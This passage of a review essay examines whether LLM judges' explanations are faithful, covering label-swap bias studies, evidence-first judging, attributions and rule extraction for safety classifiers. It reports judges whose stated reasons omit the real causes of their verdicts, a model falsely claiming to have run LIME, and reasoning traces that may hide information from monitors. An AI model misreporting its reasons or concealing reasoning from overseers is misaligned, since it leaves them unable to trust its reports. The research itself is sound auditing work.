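| GPT-4o | 16 / 0% | 16 / 0% | 8 / 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 / 0% | 11 / 0% | 46 / 5.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 / 1% | 7 / 0% | 19 / 3% |

Swapping the dates shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points, but none of its reasons mentioned a date. On the factual answers, the date appeared in 57% of Qwen3's reasons and 46% of Gemma 3's. Their choices still shifted by 32 and 37 points, so mentioning the date did not stop it from affecting their choices. The other four judges' reasons never mentioned the date on these answers either. Human or machine authorship came up in at most 2% of any judge's reasons on either dataset.

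*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) reports an earlier, smaller version of the experiment, which used only the date and source labels, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. It found even less acknowledgement of the labels than the later paper did, with no reason mentioning one. GPT-4o's shifts for the date label are identical in both papers (30 points on factual answers and 16 on stories), so the later paper probably reuses the earlier runs and can't be counted as a replication.

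These labels are sometimes relevant. A scientific answer from 1950 may well be out of date, although a short story from 1950 is no worse for its age, and a judge that cannot check the facts has some reason to trust an expert. Whether a label is relevant affects whether the judge is biased in using it, but a faithful reason would mention the label either way.

### How many verdicts changed

Marioriyad and colleagues (2026) define the shift in two ways. In the text, it is the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, but in the table captions, it is the difference between two selection rates. The tables must use the second definition because some of their entries are negative, and a share cannot be negative.

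The two definitions can give very different numbers. In *The Silent Judge*, GPT-4o compared pairs of factual answers and chose the first answer in 72 of 100 pairs when it had the 2025 label, and in 42 when it had the 1950 label. The difference is 30 points, but swapping the labels may also have moved some verdicts towards the older label, and these would cancel out in the difference. Between 30 and 86 verdicts could have changed.

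The shift therefore gives only the minimum number of verdicts that changed, and the date changed at least 71 of Claude 3 Haiku's 100 verdicts on stories. Gender labels moved the selection rates by at most 6 points, and Marioriyad and colleagues conclude from this that the judges are effectively insensitive to them. But a judge that favoured women on some topics and men on others could produce the same small difference. With only 100 pairs, a shift of a few points may also be chance.

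The mention rate covers all the reasons, including those for verdicts that the label did not change, so it doesn't show how often the judge mentioned the label when it did change the verdict. The 57% of Qwen3's reasons that mention the label could include every reason it gave for the 32 or more factual verdicts that changed, or leave out most of them. A mention also doesn't prove that the label influenced the verdict. Qwen3 referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on factual answers, but its choices moved by only 3 points. A rate of zero is easier to interpret, because it means that no reason for a changed verdict mentions the label.

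### Verdict first, reason second

Both papers treat these reasons as chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers. That is doubtful, because the prompt asks for the number of the better response first and a brief explanation second. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend only on what comes before it. A judge that follows this format therefore writes "1" or "2" before its reason, so the reason cannot have produced the verdict. At best, the reason is an accurate account of a decision already made. Gemini 2.5 Flash can reason privately before it answers, but the researchers don't report whether they had that feature switched on.

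The experiment shows that judges leave out causes when they explain their verdicts afterwards. A judge that reasons before giving its verdict might do better. All six judges date from 2025 or earlier.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested three newer judges, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash, with a different cue. The researchers took 200 answers to questions that require combining several facts, and made a copy of each with source titles, citation markers and similar formatting added but no new relevant content. The judges could call a tie, which would have been the right verdict. GPT-5.5 chose the copy with citations 85.8% of the time, and the other two did so about half the time.

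This time the judge's reasons revealed the cue, so an auditor who read them would have known what to test. When the copy with citations won, nearly every reason mentioned sources or citations, and many described the winner as better supported or easier to verify. Control versions of the copies also showed that sources mattered. Source labels alone had a strong effect, and neither extra length nor extra evidence text fully explained that effect.

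Newer models may generally disclose more, but the cue is also different. Citations are part of the answer and a respectable reason to prefer it, whereas being from 2025 would be an absurd reason to prefer a story. Qwen3's behaviour fits this explanation. The date shifted its choices by about the same amount on factual answers (32 points) and stories (29 points), but it mentioned the date in 57% of its reasons for factual answers, where a date could matter, and in only 5% for stories. If judges mainly mention cues that sound like good reasons, they will tend to leave out the ones an auditor most needs to know about. GPT-4o fits less well. Labelling a factual answer as coming from an expert moved its choices by 18 points compared with an unknown source, yet it never mentioned the expert, even though expertise would have sounded like a good reason.

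Zhao and colleagues varied how firmly they told judges in the prompt to ignore citations, but they didn't test whether putting the reason before the verdict matters.

### Fixing the evidence before the score

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tried making the judge commit to its evidence before it could express a preference. Their standard, "cue invariance", requires that once the texts *X* are fixed, the labels *C* make no difference to the verdict *r*, so that Pr(*r* | *X*, *C*) = Pr(*r* | *X*). The labels must not affect the explanation either. Tapwal and colleagues regard this as necessary for a reliable explanation but not sufficient, since a judge could ignore every label and still misreport its reasons.

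Their judges were five small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each comparing 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most of the experiments the same language model wrote both summaries in a pair, so there was little to choose between them. Two people who checked a sample of 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The judges saw each pair under five conditions:

1. without labels;
2. with labels that attributed one summary to an LLM and the other to an older summarising program;
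3. with those labels swapped;
4. with a credible-looking but uninformative badge;
5. with swapped labels, followed by a correction.

The researchers compared three ways of judging. The plain judge gives a verdict and a brief explanation. The structured judge also has to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the third method, Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on each criterion, supported by quoted passages, and is not allowed to change the notes afterwards. It then uses only these notes to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, and the scores determine the verdict.

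| Range across the five judges | Plain | Structured | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties when there are no labels | 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Extra wins for the summary with the "LLM" label | 29–49 points | 55–71 points | at most 1 point |
| Verdicts that change after the correction | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Extra wins for a padded summary | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |

The evidence-first judge was by far the most stable. The structured judge was more sensitive to labels and padding than the plain one. Its reasons also echoed the padding more often, in 48% to 70% of cases, compared with 15% to 26% for the evidence-first judge. Reasoning through criteria may make a judge more sensitive to these influences, but the structured judge's prompt also lists the verdict before the explanation, so the judge may have considered the criteria only after choosing.

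The label effect is also harder to interpret than it appears from the table. If the judges were favouring the word "LLM", they should have switched to the other summary when the labels were swapped. But the plain judges still chose the original one in 750 to 1,000 of 1,000 pairs. They may have been reacting to the presence of labels rather than to what the labels said. A separate breakdown for swapped labels shows a shift of 21 to 25 points towards the other summary, which is hard to reconcile with these counts. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

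A judge that called every pair a tie would pass all of these tests, and the evidence-first judge called ties more than 80% of the time. That is mostly correct for near-identical summaries, but the method also has to work when one text is better. Zhao and colleagues tested something similar on such pairs. In 100 of their pairs, both answers reached the right conclusion, but the one with citations left out or weakened a step in the argument. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of the 100.

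Telling the judges to put correctness first made them worse at telling the answers apart. Claude called ties on 28.5% of these comparisons and DeepSeek on 21%. Under the strictest prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the better answer only 2% of the time. A two-step method did much better. One model call turned each answer into a record of its conclusion, supporting steps and omissions, without the citations, and a second call compared the records. Five judges, including two open models, then chose the better answer at least 96.5% of the time and never chose the worse one.

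Gathering the evidence first therefore doesn't have to weaken a judge's ability to tell answers apart, though this version costs five to six times as much as a single call. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the judging happens in the first call, because it records what each answer leaves out.

Evidence-first judging helps an auditor because the reasons can influence the verdict. If the auditor changes a note and reruns the scoring, the score should change too. But the labels can still affect the notes. Tapwal and colleagues' judge sees the labels while it writes its notes, and might look harder for faults in the summary labeled as the older program's. The auditor can check whether the quotations are genuine, but will find it harder to check whether the judge chose them fairly.

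### True reasons that don't help

Even when a reason is accurate, acting on it may not change the verdict. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a suitable home, either of which alone bars it from admission. A language model, Gemma 4 12B, reads the rules and explains that the family's assets are too high. This is true, but if the family reduces its assets and applies again, it will be refused because of the home.

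Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites, without changing what the person asked for, would reverse the decision. When there are several grounds for refusal, the explanation has to cite at least one changeable fact from each. Citing a single ground is enough only if it shares such a fact with all the others. He tested this on seven sets of rules, covering housing, food assistance, student aid and access to software systems. In six of them, at least 95% of the refusals with two or more grounds had no single ground that was enough.

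Among 20 language models, the smaller open ones, with 8 to 21 billion parameters, gave recourse-valid explanations for 23% to 70% of the refusals with several grounds, while the frontier models did so for 92% to 99%. For refusals with four or more grounds, even the frontier models averaged only 84%. Citing a true ground barely predicted whether an explanation was recourse-valid. Of the 17,859 explanations that fully covered a true ground, 37% would have left the person with another refusal.

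When Arunkumar asked LLM judges whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations one of the top two ratings, with little difference between explanations that would help and those that would not. When he asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna would rank a randomly chosen helpful explanation above an unhelpful one 97% of the time. For Qwen3.8 27B, a weaker judge, the figure was 67%.

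In these experiments, written rules determined the decision and the language model only described it. The experiments therefore test whether an explanation is useful, not whether an AI judge reports its own reasons faithfully. But the same difficulty can arise with a judge. Suppose an essay grader gives its lowest mark to any essay that is either too short or full of spelling mistakes, and a pupil's essay is both. The pupil reads that the spelling was poor, corrects it and gets the same mark because the essay is still too short. A counterfactual test that changed only the spelling would mislead an auditor into thinking spelling didn't matter, as with the bonus for headings or bullet points.

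Arunkumar could calculate the right answer because he had the rules, but no one has such rules for an LLM judge, so its advice needs a counterfactual test. In his experiments, asking for a complete list of grounds also raised the share of recourse-valid explanations by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models with the most room to improve. An AI judge's list could still omit grounds that affected its verdict.

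Defenders of written reasons can reply that people's explanations are selective too, and the citation experiment supports their claim that even incomplete reasons can suggest cues to test. A wrong lead wastes only the time it takes to run the test. Relying on incomplete reasons to rule out a bias is much less safe. An auditor who searched Claude 3 Haiku's reasons for mentions of dates would find none, and would clear it of a bias that changed at least 71 verdicts in 100.

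### Reasoning written before the answer

Frontier models now commonly write a long reasoning trace before they answer, so a judge built on one appears to avoid the verdict-first problem. But *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways such a trace can be unfaithful. The model may settle on its answer early and then justify it. It may need to write the text to do its computation, even though the words don't describe that computation. Or it may hide information in its choice and order of words.

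No single test catches all three. The label-swapping experiment tests an LLM judge for the first. To test for the second, an auditor can cut or alter part of the reasoning and see whether the verdict changes as it should. To test for the third, the auditor can reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. If the verdicts get worse, the exact wording carried information that a human reader would miss.

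Recent evidence on frontier models is mixed. Mayne and colleagues, cited by Davies and Bearman, evaluated 18 of them and argue that models' explanations of themselves help predict what they do. OpenAI has said that monitoring reasoning traces would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 if the monitor had been running. But OpenAI also reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, meaning that its reasoning is less useful for overseeing it than that of earlier models. Astra can also do many more tasks without written reasoning and is better at controlling what its reasoning contains. Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though still legible. Anthropic keeps finding some unfaithful reasoning in its audits, but less of it in more powerful models. None of the three companies publishes a full set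 of faithfulness tests.

Most of this work is about catching harmful behaviour, which is a different task from explaining a score. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) separates the link between a model's computation and its reasoning trace from the link between the trace and whoever monitors it, each with its own limits. A monitor can do well on the second link if the trace contains a model's plan to cheat. A preference for recent dates involves no plan and could change a verdict without appearing in the trace. A judge may also need little written reasoning to choose between two short answers, which gives less reason to expect the trace to contain the cause of its verdict.

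An outside auditor may be unable to investigate any of this, because developers have reasons to withhold raw traces. One is that competitors could train models on them. Davies and Bearman recommend giving qualified third parties access to the traces and to relevant details of the model's architecture, because outsiders cannot reproduce a developer's other measurements without the traces.

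## Are word and sentence attributions more faithful than the judge's own account?

An auditor can ask a judge to name the words or sentences that mattered instead of writing a free explanation. The judge's answer then has the same form as an attribution, so the auditor can test both by changing the words or sentences each one names and running the judge again. Researchers have compared the two for lesson ratings, database matching and hate-speech detection. Attributions usually score higher, but partly because of how the researchers built the tests.

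### Rating lessons

*From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) studies automated ratings of teaching. The data were 6,005 transcribed segments of primary-school maths lessons, most 15 minutes long. One expert had rated each segment from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback. The researchers fine-tuned eight small language models on 4,775 segments, then had these models and nine prompted LLMs score the remaining 1,230.

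For the fine-tuned models, SHAP identified the ten sentences that most influenced each score. The LLMs received a numbered list of sentences and returned the numbers of the ten they rated most influential. The researchers deleted the ten sentences one at a time and had the same model rescore the transcript after each deletion.

After ten deletions, the average score had fallen by 0.05 to 0.33 points for the fine-tuned models, where SHAP chose the sentences, and by 0.03 to 0.39 points for the LLMs, which chose their own. The mean falls were almost the same, at 0.18 and 0.17. Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is substantially more faithful, but these figures don't show that. Comparing each fall with the spread of the model's scores supports their conclusion better, because the fine-tuned models gave nearly every lesson about a 4, which makes a fall of 0.2 large for them. Divided by the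 standard deviation of each model's scores, the falls are 0.24 to 1.08 for SHAP's sentences and 0.04 to 0.34 for the LLMs' choices.

Even so, the study can't separate the effect of the explanation method from that of the model, because SHAP explained only the fine-tuned models and only the LLMs chose their own sentences. The fine-tuned models had also learned very little. Their average error was 0.96 to 1.00 points, compared with 0.96 for giving every lesson the same middling score. The LLMs' errors were larger, at 1.02 to 1.98 points.

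The prompt gave the LLMs a score that a model had produced but told them an expert had assigned it, so they were not quite explaining themselves, either. The prompt tested plausibility, because a good answer would name the sentences that ought to matter to an expert.

In the nearest thing to a direct comparison, the researchers took the sentences SHAP had picked for three fine-tuned models and deleted them from the transcripts the LLMs scored. The table shows how far each LLM's average score fell after ten deletions. A negative number means the score rose.

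| LLM | Its own ten sentences | SHAP's sentences from three other models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.39 | 1.28, 1.33, 1.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | −0.57, 0.10, 0.13 |
| Mistral Small | 0.03 | −0.16, 0.03, 0.05 |

For Qwen3, the sentences SHAP found mattered over three times as much as the ones Qwen3 named, even though SHAP was explaining a different model. For the other two LLMs, the results were mixed. Bueno and colleagues note that the score often jumped at the first deletion and then hardly moved, which is strange for a rating of a whole lesson.

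### Matching records

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, applied both kinds of explanation to the same models. Entity resolution means deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, such as whether a "Nikon D850" in one catalogue is the "Nikon D750" in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B made these decisions on ten datasets. For each decision, the model also rated how important each field or word was and proposed an edit to the records that would reverse the decision.

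Three post-hoc methods explained the same decisions by altering the records and querying the model again. LEMON is a version of LIME for pairs of records. CERTA copies values from other records into the pair until the decision flips, and counts how often each field was involved. MINUN searches for the shortest series of edits that flips the decision.

The researchers tested the importance ratings by removing the top-rated 10% of fields or words, then larger shares up to 90%. At each step they recorded the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. They measured faithfulness by the area under the resulting curve, where smaller is better, as in other deletion tests. The area was below 0.1 for the post-hoc methods, compared with 0.15 to 0.32 for the models' own ratings of fields.

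The validity of the proposed edits is the share that reverse the decision when the model receives the edited records. At the field level, validity was 0.82 to 1 for post-hoc methods and 0.63 to 0.81 for edits the models proposed themselves.

The gap in validity is partly a result of how the methods work. CERTA and MINUN keep editing until the decision flips, so their edits have already passed the test, which is why CERTA scored 1 on every dataset. The models' own scores are more informative. In roughly a fifth to a third of cases, a model was wrong about what would change its decision, even though it only had to name one edit that worked.

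The faithfulness measure has a different weakness. It uses F1, which compares the model's decisions with the correct answers rather than with its original decisions. If the model was wrong to begin with, removing the field responsible can make it right, which raises F1 and makes an accurate explanation look unfaithful. This may help explain why Claude's ratings seemed much less faithful for its wrong decisions than for its right ones (the difference in area was nearly 0.5 with two of the three prompts). F1 can't be the whole reason, because the post-hoc methods showed almost no difference between right and wrong decisions. If the effect is real, Claude's account of itself is least faithful for the decisions an auditor most wants explained.

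Teofili and colleagues also asked each model, 20 times, how it had arrived at its ratings. None of the models had run an attribution algorithm. Claude described a rule of thumb similar to LIME and made clear that it had not run LIME. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and supplied the formulas, but in several answers it called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Llama described a different method from one record to the next.

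The models' own ratings still helped narrow the search. The researchers' hybrid method, ELLMER, collects the fields or words a model names most often under three different prompts, then tests only those with a post-hoc method. Its explanations were about as good as those of the full post-hoc methods and cost up to ten times less.

Matching records is simpler than judging quality because there is a correct answer, most of the datasets have only three to eight fields per record, and a single model number can decide whether two records match. A judge comparing two essays has hundreds of words to weigh and often no correct answer. On one artificial dataset with 105 fields per record, the models' own explanations became much worse and the post-hoc attributions slightly worse, which suggests that size alone can make explanations less reliable.

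### Finding bias in hate-speech classifiers

Hate-speech classifiers sometimes react to the mere mention of a group. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested whether attributions reveal this. They measured this reaction by replacing the words for one group with words for another ("black" with "white", for example) and recording how far the classifier's probability moved. They checked whether predictions that moved further also had larger attributions on the group words. The answer differed across three possible uses of the attributions.

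The right attribution method could detect biased predictions. For racial bias in BERT, a small language model, the correlation between attribution and bias was 0.62 for occlusion, which removes one word at a time, but only 0.21 for Kernel SHAP. For Qwen3 4B, a prompted LLM, the correlation was about 0.32 for methods based on gradient size and 0.02 for Kernel SHAP.

The attributions also did better than the model's own account. When the researchers showed Qwen3 4B 4,000 of its own predictions and asked which ones relied on bias, it flagged 86, and those were less biased than the rest. The model did better when asked to pick the five words that mattered most. When its picks included a group word, swapping the group changed the probability by 3.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.5 points for the other predictions. But when a gradient method sorted the predictions into two halves,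 the average changes were 5.0 and 0.1 points.

Attributions were unreliable for choosing the fairest model. Wang and colleagues ranked several versions of each classifier by the average attribution on group words. No attribution method consistently matched the simpler approach of swapping the group words in a set of validation examples, which ranked the versions of the prompted LLMs perfectly. They suspect that debiasing a model changes its attributions as well as its behaviour, so that attributions from two versions aren't comparable. A company that reports lower attributions on group words in its new classifier therefore hasn't shown that the classifier is fairer.

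Penalizing large attributions on group words during training reduced several kinds of unfairness, usually with little loss of accuracy. With one version of integrated gradients on BERT, the gap in the share of hate speech missed between comments about black and white people fell from 8.9 to 2.1 points. But the gap in false alarms grew from 1.0 to 3.3 points, even in models selected to keep that gap small.

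Wang and colleagues also ran deletion tests of faithfulness and found no clear link between how well a method did on them and how well it detected bias. On BERT, the method that did best when its top words were masked had a correlation with bias of 0.40, while plain attention weights did much worse on the masking test but reached 0.62. A deletion test covers every word and measures the effect of removing it, whereas an auditor looking for bias wants to know what happens when a few particular words are replaced with others.

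An auditor who already has a list of group words can do the swap in one or two extra runs. Attributions are more useful when the list is incomplete or there is no natural word to swap in. In one test, Wang and colleagues gave the methods only a handful of gendered pronouns, while the ground truth used 222 words per gender. The methods detected bias almost as well as they did with the full list.

### Translation errors that people have marked

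Machine translation has its own AI evaluators, usually called metrics, which score each translated sentence. Professional annotators can mark the wrong words, and researchers can compare attributions with those marks. Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2021) organised a competition based on this comparison, described in *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation*. Up to four annotators rated each translation and highlighted the words that explained their rating. The competing systems had to predict the rating and give the highlighted words the highest attributions.

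The main measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen error word gets a higher share than a randomly chosen correct word, so guessing scores 0.5. On the translated sentences in four language pairs, LIME scored 0.40 to 0.63 and SHAP 0.52 to 0.67. The winning system scored 0.85 to 0.95, but its developers had trained it on artificial examples with the wrong words labelled. That training taught it to find errors, so its high AUC doesn't show that its sentence score depended on them.

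The organisers say they set out to measure plausibility, and agreement with human marks alone can't show more than that. Suppose a metric gives low scores to sentences with rare names because translation systems often get such sentences wrong. A faithful attribution would highlight the name even when the system translated it correctly, and so would disagree with the annotators, while one that highlighted the real error would agree with them but be unfaithful. Agreement is evidence of faithfulness only if the metric used the errors. On Romanian, LIME explained a metric whose scores had a correlation of 0.90 with people's ratings, but LIME's explanations had an AUC of only 0.63. The competition results don't show whether LIME misrepresented the metric or the metric predicted the ratings without relying on the errors.

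*Lost in Interpretation* (2026) tested explanations in several languages and found a correlation of 0.67 between their overlap with passages people had marked and people's ratings of how plausible the explanations were.

COMET is a widely used metric that compares a translation with the source sentence and a human reference translation. In *The Inside Story*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) argue that COMET and a similar metric, UniTE, use information about individual words that corresponds to translation errors. Their best attributions had an average AUC of 0.68 for COMET and 0.69 for UniTE, measured against errors that experts had marked.

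The best method for COMET is weak evidence for this claim. It looks up the closest match for each translated word among COMET's internal representations of the reference, and flags words without a good match. This calculation doesn't use the score, so the method would flag the same words even if COMET's final layers ignored them. A method that uses the score's gradients did almost as well, at 0.67, and is better evidence. Rei and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine how COMET's final layers combine the sentence representations into a score.

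Rei and colleagues also added serious errors to correct translations by changing a number or a name, reversing a negation or inserting invented text. Attributions for COMET located the invented text well but the other errors poorly. They infer that COMET itself is insensitive to small, local mistakes, perhaps because it encodes each sentence separately. Poor attributions could also explain this result, but earlier studies of the metrics' behavior had pointed to the same weakness. Comparing COMET's scores before and after changing a number would test this directly, without attributions.

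Newer evaluators mark errors or write out their reasons, and the meaning of "faithfulness" has changed with them. *Remedy-R* (2025) presents a translation metric that explains its scores in prose. To measure faithfulness, another language model reads the source, the translation and the explanation, and checks that the explanation doesn't invent or misquote anything. This check is useful, but the checker never sees the score, so an explanation can pass perfectly even if the errors it describes had nothing to do with the score. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) is clearer about what it measures. It reports how well LLM evaluators find error passages separately from how well they pick the better of two translations.

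### What a word's share cannot express

A word-by-word explanation can't capture some of an evaluator's reasons, however faithful the method. Omissions are the clearest example. Fomicheva and colleagues let annotators highlight source words that the translation had left out, but this fails when the source has no corresponding word. Russian has no articles, so when an English translation from Russian leaves out "the", neither text has a word to highlight. An LLM judge often has no source text. If it marks down an answer about storing cooked rice for not saying to cool the rice quickly, there is no word in the answer to highlight. The auditor has to guess what is missing, add it and run the judge again.

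Attributions can mislead in a subtler way when a judge compares two answers. Suppose the judge prefers answer A to answer B by 1 point, and both contain the same false claim, which lowers each score by 3 points. Deleting the claim from A widens A's lead to 4, while deleting it from B puts B ahead by 2. An attribution of A's lead therefore gives the claim −3 in A and +3 in B, which may well be the largest shares in either text. Yet the claim had no effect on which answer won, because removing it from both leaves A ahead by 1. The same problem occurs in record matching, where "D850" and "D750" each get a share but the reason for the decision is that they differ.

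Other reasons concern the text as a whole. If an essay contradicts itself, deleting either of the two conflicting sentences removes the contradiction, so a Shapley value splits the penalty between them. The attribution then shows two faulty sentences, although each would be fine without the other. Poor organisation is even harder to attribute to particular sentences, because deleting them doesn't put the rest in a better order. In long texts, each sentence also tends to have little effect on the score. The lesson transcripts could run to more than 200 sentences, and deleting the ten that mattered most to a fine-tuned model moved its average score by at most a third of a point.

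Wang and colleagues excluded from their study judges that reason before they answer, because the attributions fell mainly on the model's own reasoning rather than on the text it was classifying.

Auditors can avoid some of these problems by attributing the score to traits such as length, order or tone instead of to words. But somebody has to think of each trait and then write versions of the text that differ only in that trait, whereas a computer can delete words automatically.

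## Can an evaluator be described by rules or features that people can read?

A language model, rather than a person, can propose the traits. Gajcin and colleagues do this to explain safety classifiers. Their algorithm CLoVE explains single verdicts, and another, GloVE, merges those explanations into a list of rules that describes the whole classifier.

### From one verdict to a list of rules

In their worked example, CLoVE explains the "harmful" label on the cook's question about fish heads in four steps.

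1. A separate language model argues for each possible verdict and condenses each argument into a few concepts. The classifier can't do this itself, because it outputs only labels.
2. LIME finds the words that pushed the classifier towards each verdict. "Cut off" counts towards "harmful", while "fish" and "cooking" count towards "harmless".
3. Another prompt to a language model checks each concept against those words and drops any that the words don't support.
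4. The remaining concepts make up the explanation: harmful *because* of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", *despite* the "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry".

The check in step 3 seems lenient, since "fish" and "cooking" are hardly evidence of a genuine inquiry.

GloVE collects the explanations of many prompts and groups concepts with similar meanings. It might group "cutting off heads" with "stabbing". A language model suggests several names for the group, such as "violent acts", and a program called FactReasoner estimates how likely each concept is to imply each name. The name that covers the most concepts replaces them and keeps their links to the "despite" concepts. After several rounds, GloVE extracts rules such as "harmful if violent acts, despite culinary context".

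These rules are harder to apply than they look. A rule with a "despite" part applies only if the prompt contains the main concept and at least one of the "despite" concepts. Taken literally, the rule above applies to the cook's question but not to a question about cutting off heads without any culinary context. If another prompt produced the reverse rule, "harmless if culinary context, despite violent acts", both rules would apply to the cook's question, and neither algorithm includes a step for choosing between them. Deciding whether a prompt contains "distressing imagery" also leaves about as much room for judgement as deciding whether it is "harmful".

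CLoVE doesn't test whether its concepts are enough to flip the verdict, although Gajcin and colleagues claim that it verifies this. It uses LIME to rerun the classifier with words missing, but no step adds or removes a concept and then reruns the classifier. A counterfactual test could give the classifier a question about how to cut the heads off some roses. If the classifier still answered "harmful", the phrase "cut the heads off" would be enough to produce that verdict without any distressing imagery.

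They also call the final rules provably faithful. They prove that merging preserves the links between concepts, and they prove a lower bound on the probability of a merged concept given the original ones. The bound shrinks with every round. With a threshold of 0.9, five rounds multiply it by 0.59. But both proofs compare the rules with CLoVE's explanations, not with the classifier, so they would hold even if all those explanations were wrong.

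### How often the rules agree with the classifier

The evidence about the classifier itself is fidelity, the share of prompts on which the rules and the classifier give the same verdict. Gajcin and colleagues measured fidelity for Granite Guardian and Llama Guard on seven datasets, comparing GloVE with GELPE, an older method that finds influential words and fits a decision tree to them.

| Dataset | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | Llama Guard: GloVE | Llama Guard: GELPE |
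|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

GloVE did at least as well as GELPE on every dataset for Granite Guardian, but was ahead on only one for Llama Guard.

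Some of GloVE's highest fidelity scores mean little. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) lists the datasets on which IBM tested its classifier, and two of them, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, contain only harmful prompts. If a classifier flags every prompt in such a dataset, the rule "everything is harmful" has perfect fidelity. The model card for *Granite Guardian 3.2 5B*, the version GloVE explained, gives an F1 score of 1.00 on SimpleSafetyTests, so the classifier flagged practically every prompt. On that dataset, the rule would have higher fidelity than GloVE's 0.95.

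On HarmBench, by contrast, the model card gives Granite Guardian an F1 of 0.80. HarmBench has no harmless prompts, so false alarms are impossible. If *R* is the share of prompts flagged, then 0.80 = 2*R* / (1 + *R*), and *R* is about 0.67. The one-line rule would therefore agree with Granite Guardian about two-thirds of the time, compared with 98% for GloVE. On this dataset, GloVE's rules captured something real about which harmful prompts the classifier misses.

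A single rule that flags every prompt would explain the results for Llama Guard well. GELPE's fidelity was 0.99 on both all-harmful datasets, and its rules were slightly more accurate than Llama Guard itself. Flagging every prompt would produce exactly those results if Llama Guard missed one prompt in a hundred.

The same thing can happen when most prompts are harmless, as in OpenAI's moderation dataset. Gajcin and colleagues also ran GloVE without FactReasoner, and its F1 score for fidelity to Llama Guard on this dataset was 0. The rules never agreed with Llama Guard that a prompt was harmful, as would happen if they called every prompt harmless. Their fidelity was still 0.73, higher than the full method's 0.56 in the same comparison. SafeRLHF and BeaverTails are more informative because they have a more even mix of harmful and harmless examples. On those datasets, GloVE's rules agreed with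 the classifiers on 70% to 84% of examples.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

Gajcin and colleagues treat fidelity and faithfulness as the same, but a rule can give the same verdict as an evaluator for a different reason. Suppose a classifier flags prompts that contain the word "smash", but the rule describing it mentions an intent to destroy property. The two will agree on most prompts, because people who write about smashing things often do mean damage. They will disagree on "How do I smash a ball in tennis?", an example from Padhi and colleagues. On XSTest, which was built to catch this sort of overreaction, GloVE's fidelity was only 0.74 for Granite Guardian and 0.60 for Llama Guard.

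Gajcin and colleagues present the robustness of GloVE's rules as a strength, but it is also worrying, because a description of a classifier should fail where the classifier fails. When they added unrelated text before and after prompts from OpenAI's dataset, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, while the accuracy of GloVE's rules rose by 4. The rules and Granite Guardian had been about equally accurate on this dataset, so after the change they must have disagreed on nearly a third of the prompts. An auditor who read only the rules would not know that adding unrelated text to a prompt could confuse Granite Guardian.

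The rules also had little measurable effect on people's understanding. Gajcin et al. recruited 18 IBM colleagues, gave one group GloVE's explanations and the other GELPE's, and asked each person to predict the classifier's verdict on ten XSTest prompts. The GloVE group was right 60% of the time and the GELPE group 58%, which is not a significant difference. If the groups were the same size, the gap is about two predictions out of the 90 in each group.

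No group worked without an explanation, so the study can't show whether either method helped. Even someone who applied GloVE's rules perfectly would have been limited by the rules' fidelity on XSTest. Participants still rated GloVE higher on every measure of satisfaction, and the difference in perceived usefulness was significant (*p* = 0.04). One significant result among several ratings from 18 people is weak evidence. If it holds up, people found GloVE's rules more useful even though the rules didn't help them predict the classifier any better, so an auditor who asked users whether the explanations helped would get the wrong answer. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that participants struggled to understand the rules.

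A readable stand-in for an evaluator can be a set of weighted concepts instead of a list of rules. In *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart use a language model to name concepts that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones, then fit a regression that relates those concepts to the preferences of people, LLM judges or reward models. The regression's weights are easier to apply than GloVE's "despite" clauses, but they still describe a pattern in the verdicts that the evaluator may have produced in some other way.

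### Rudin's argument

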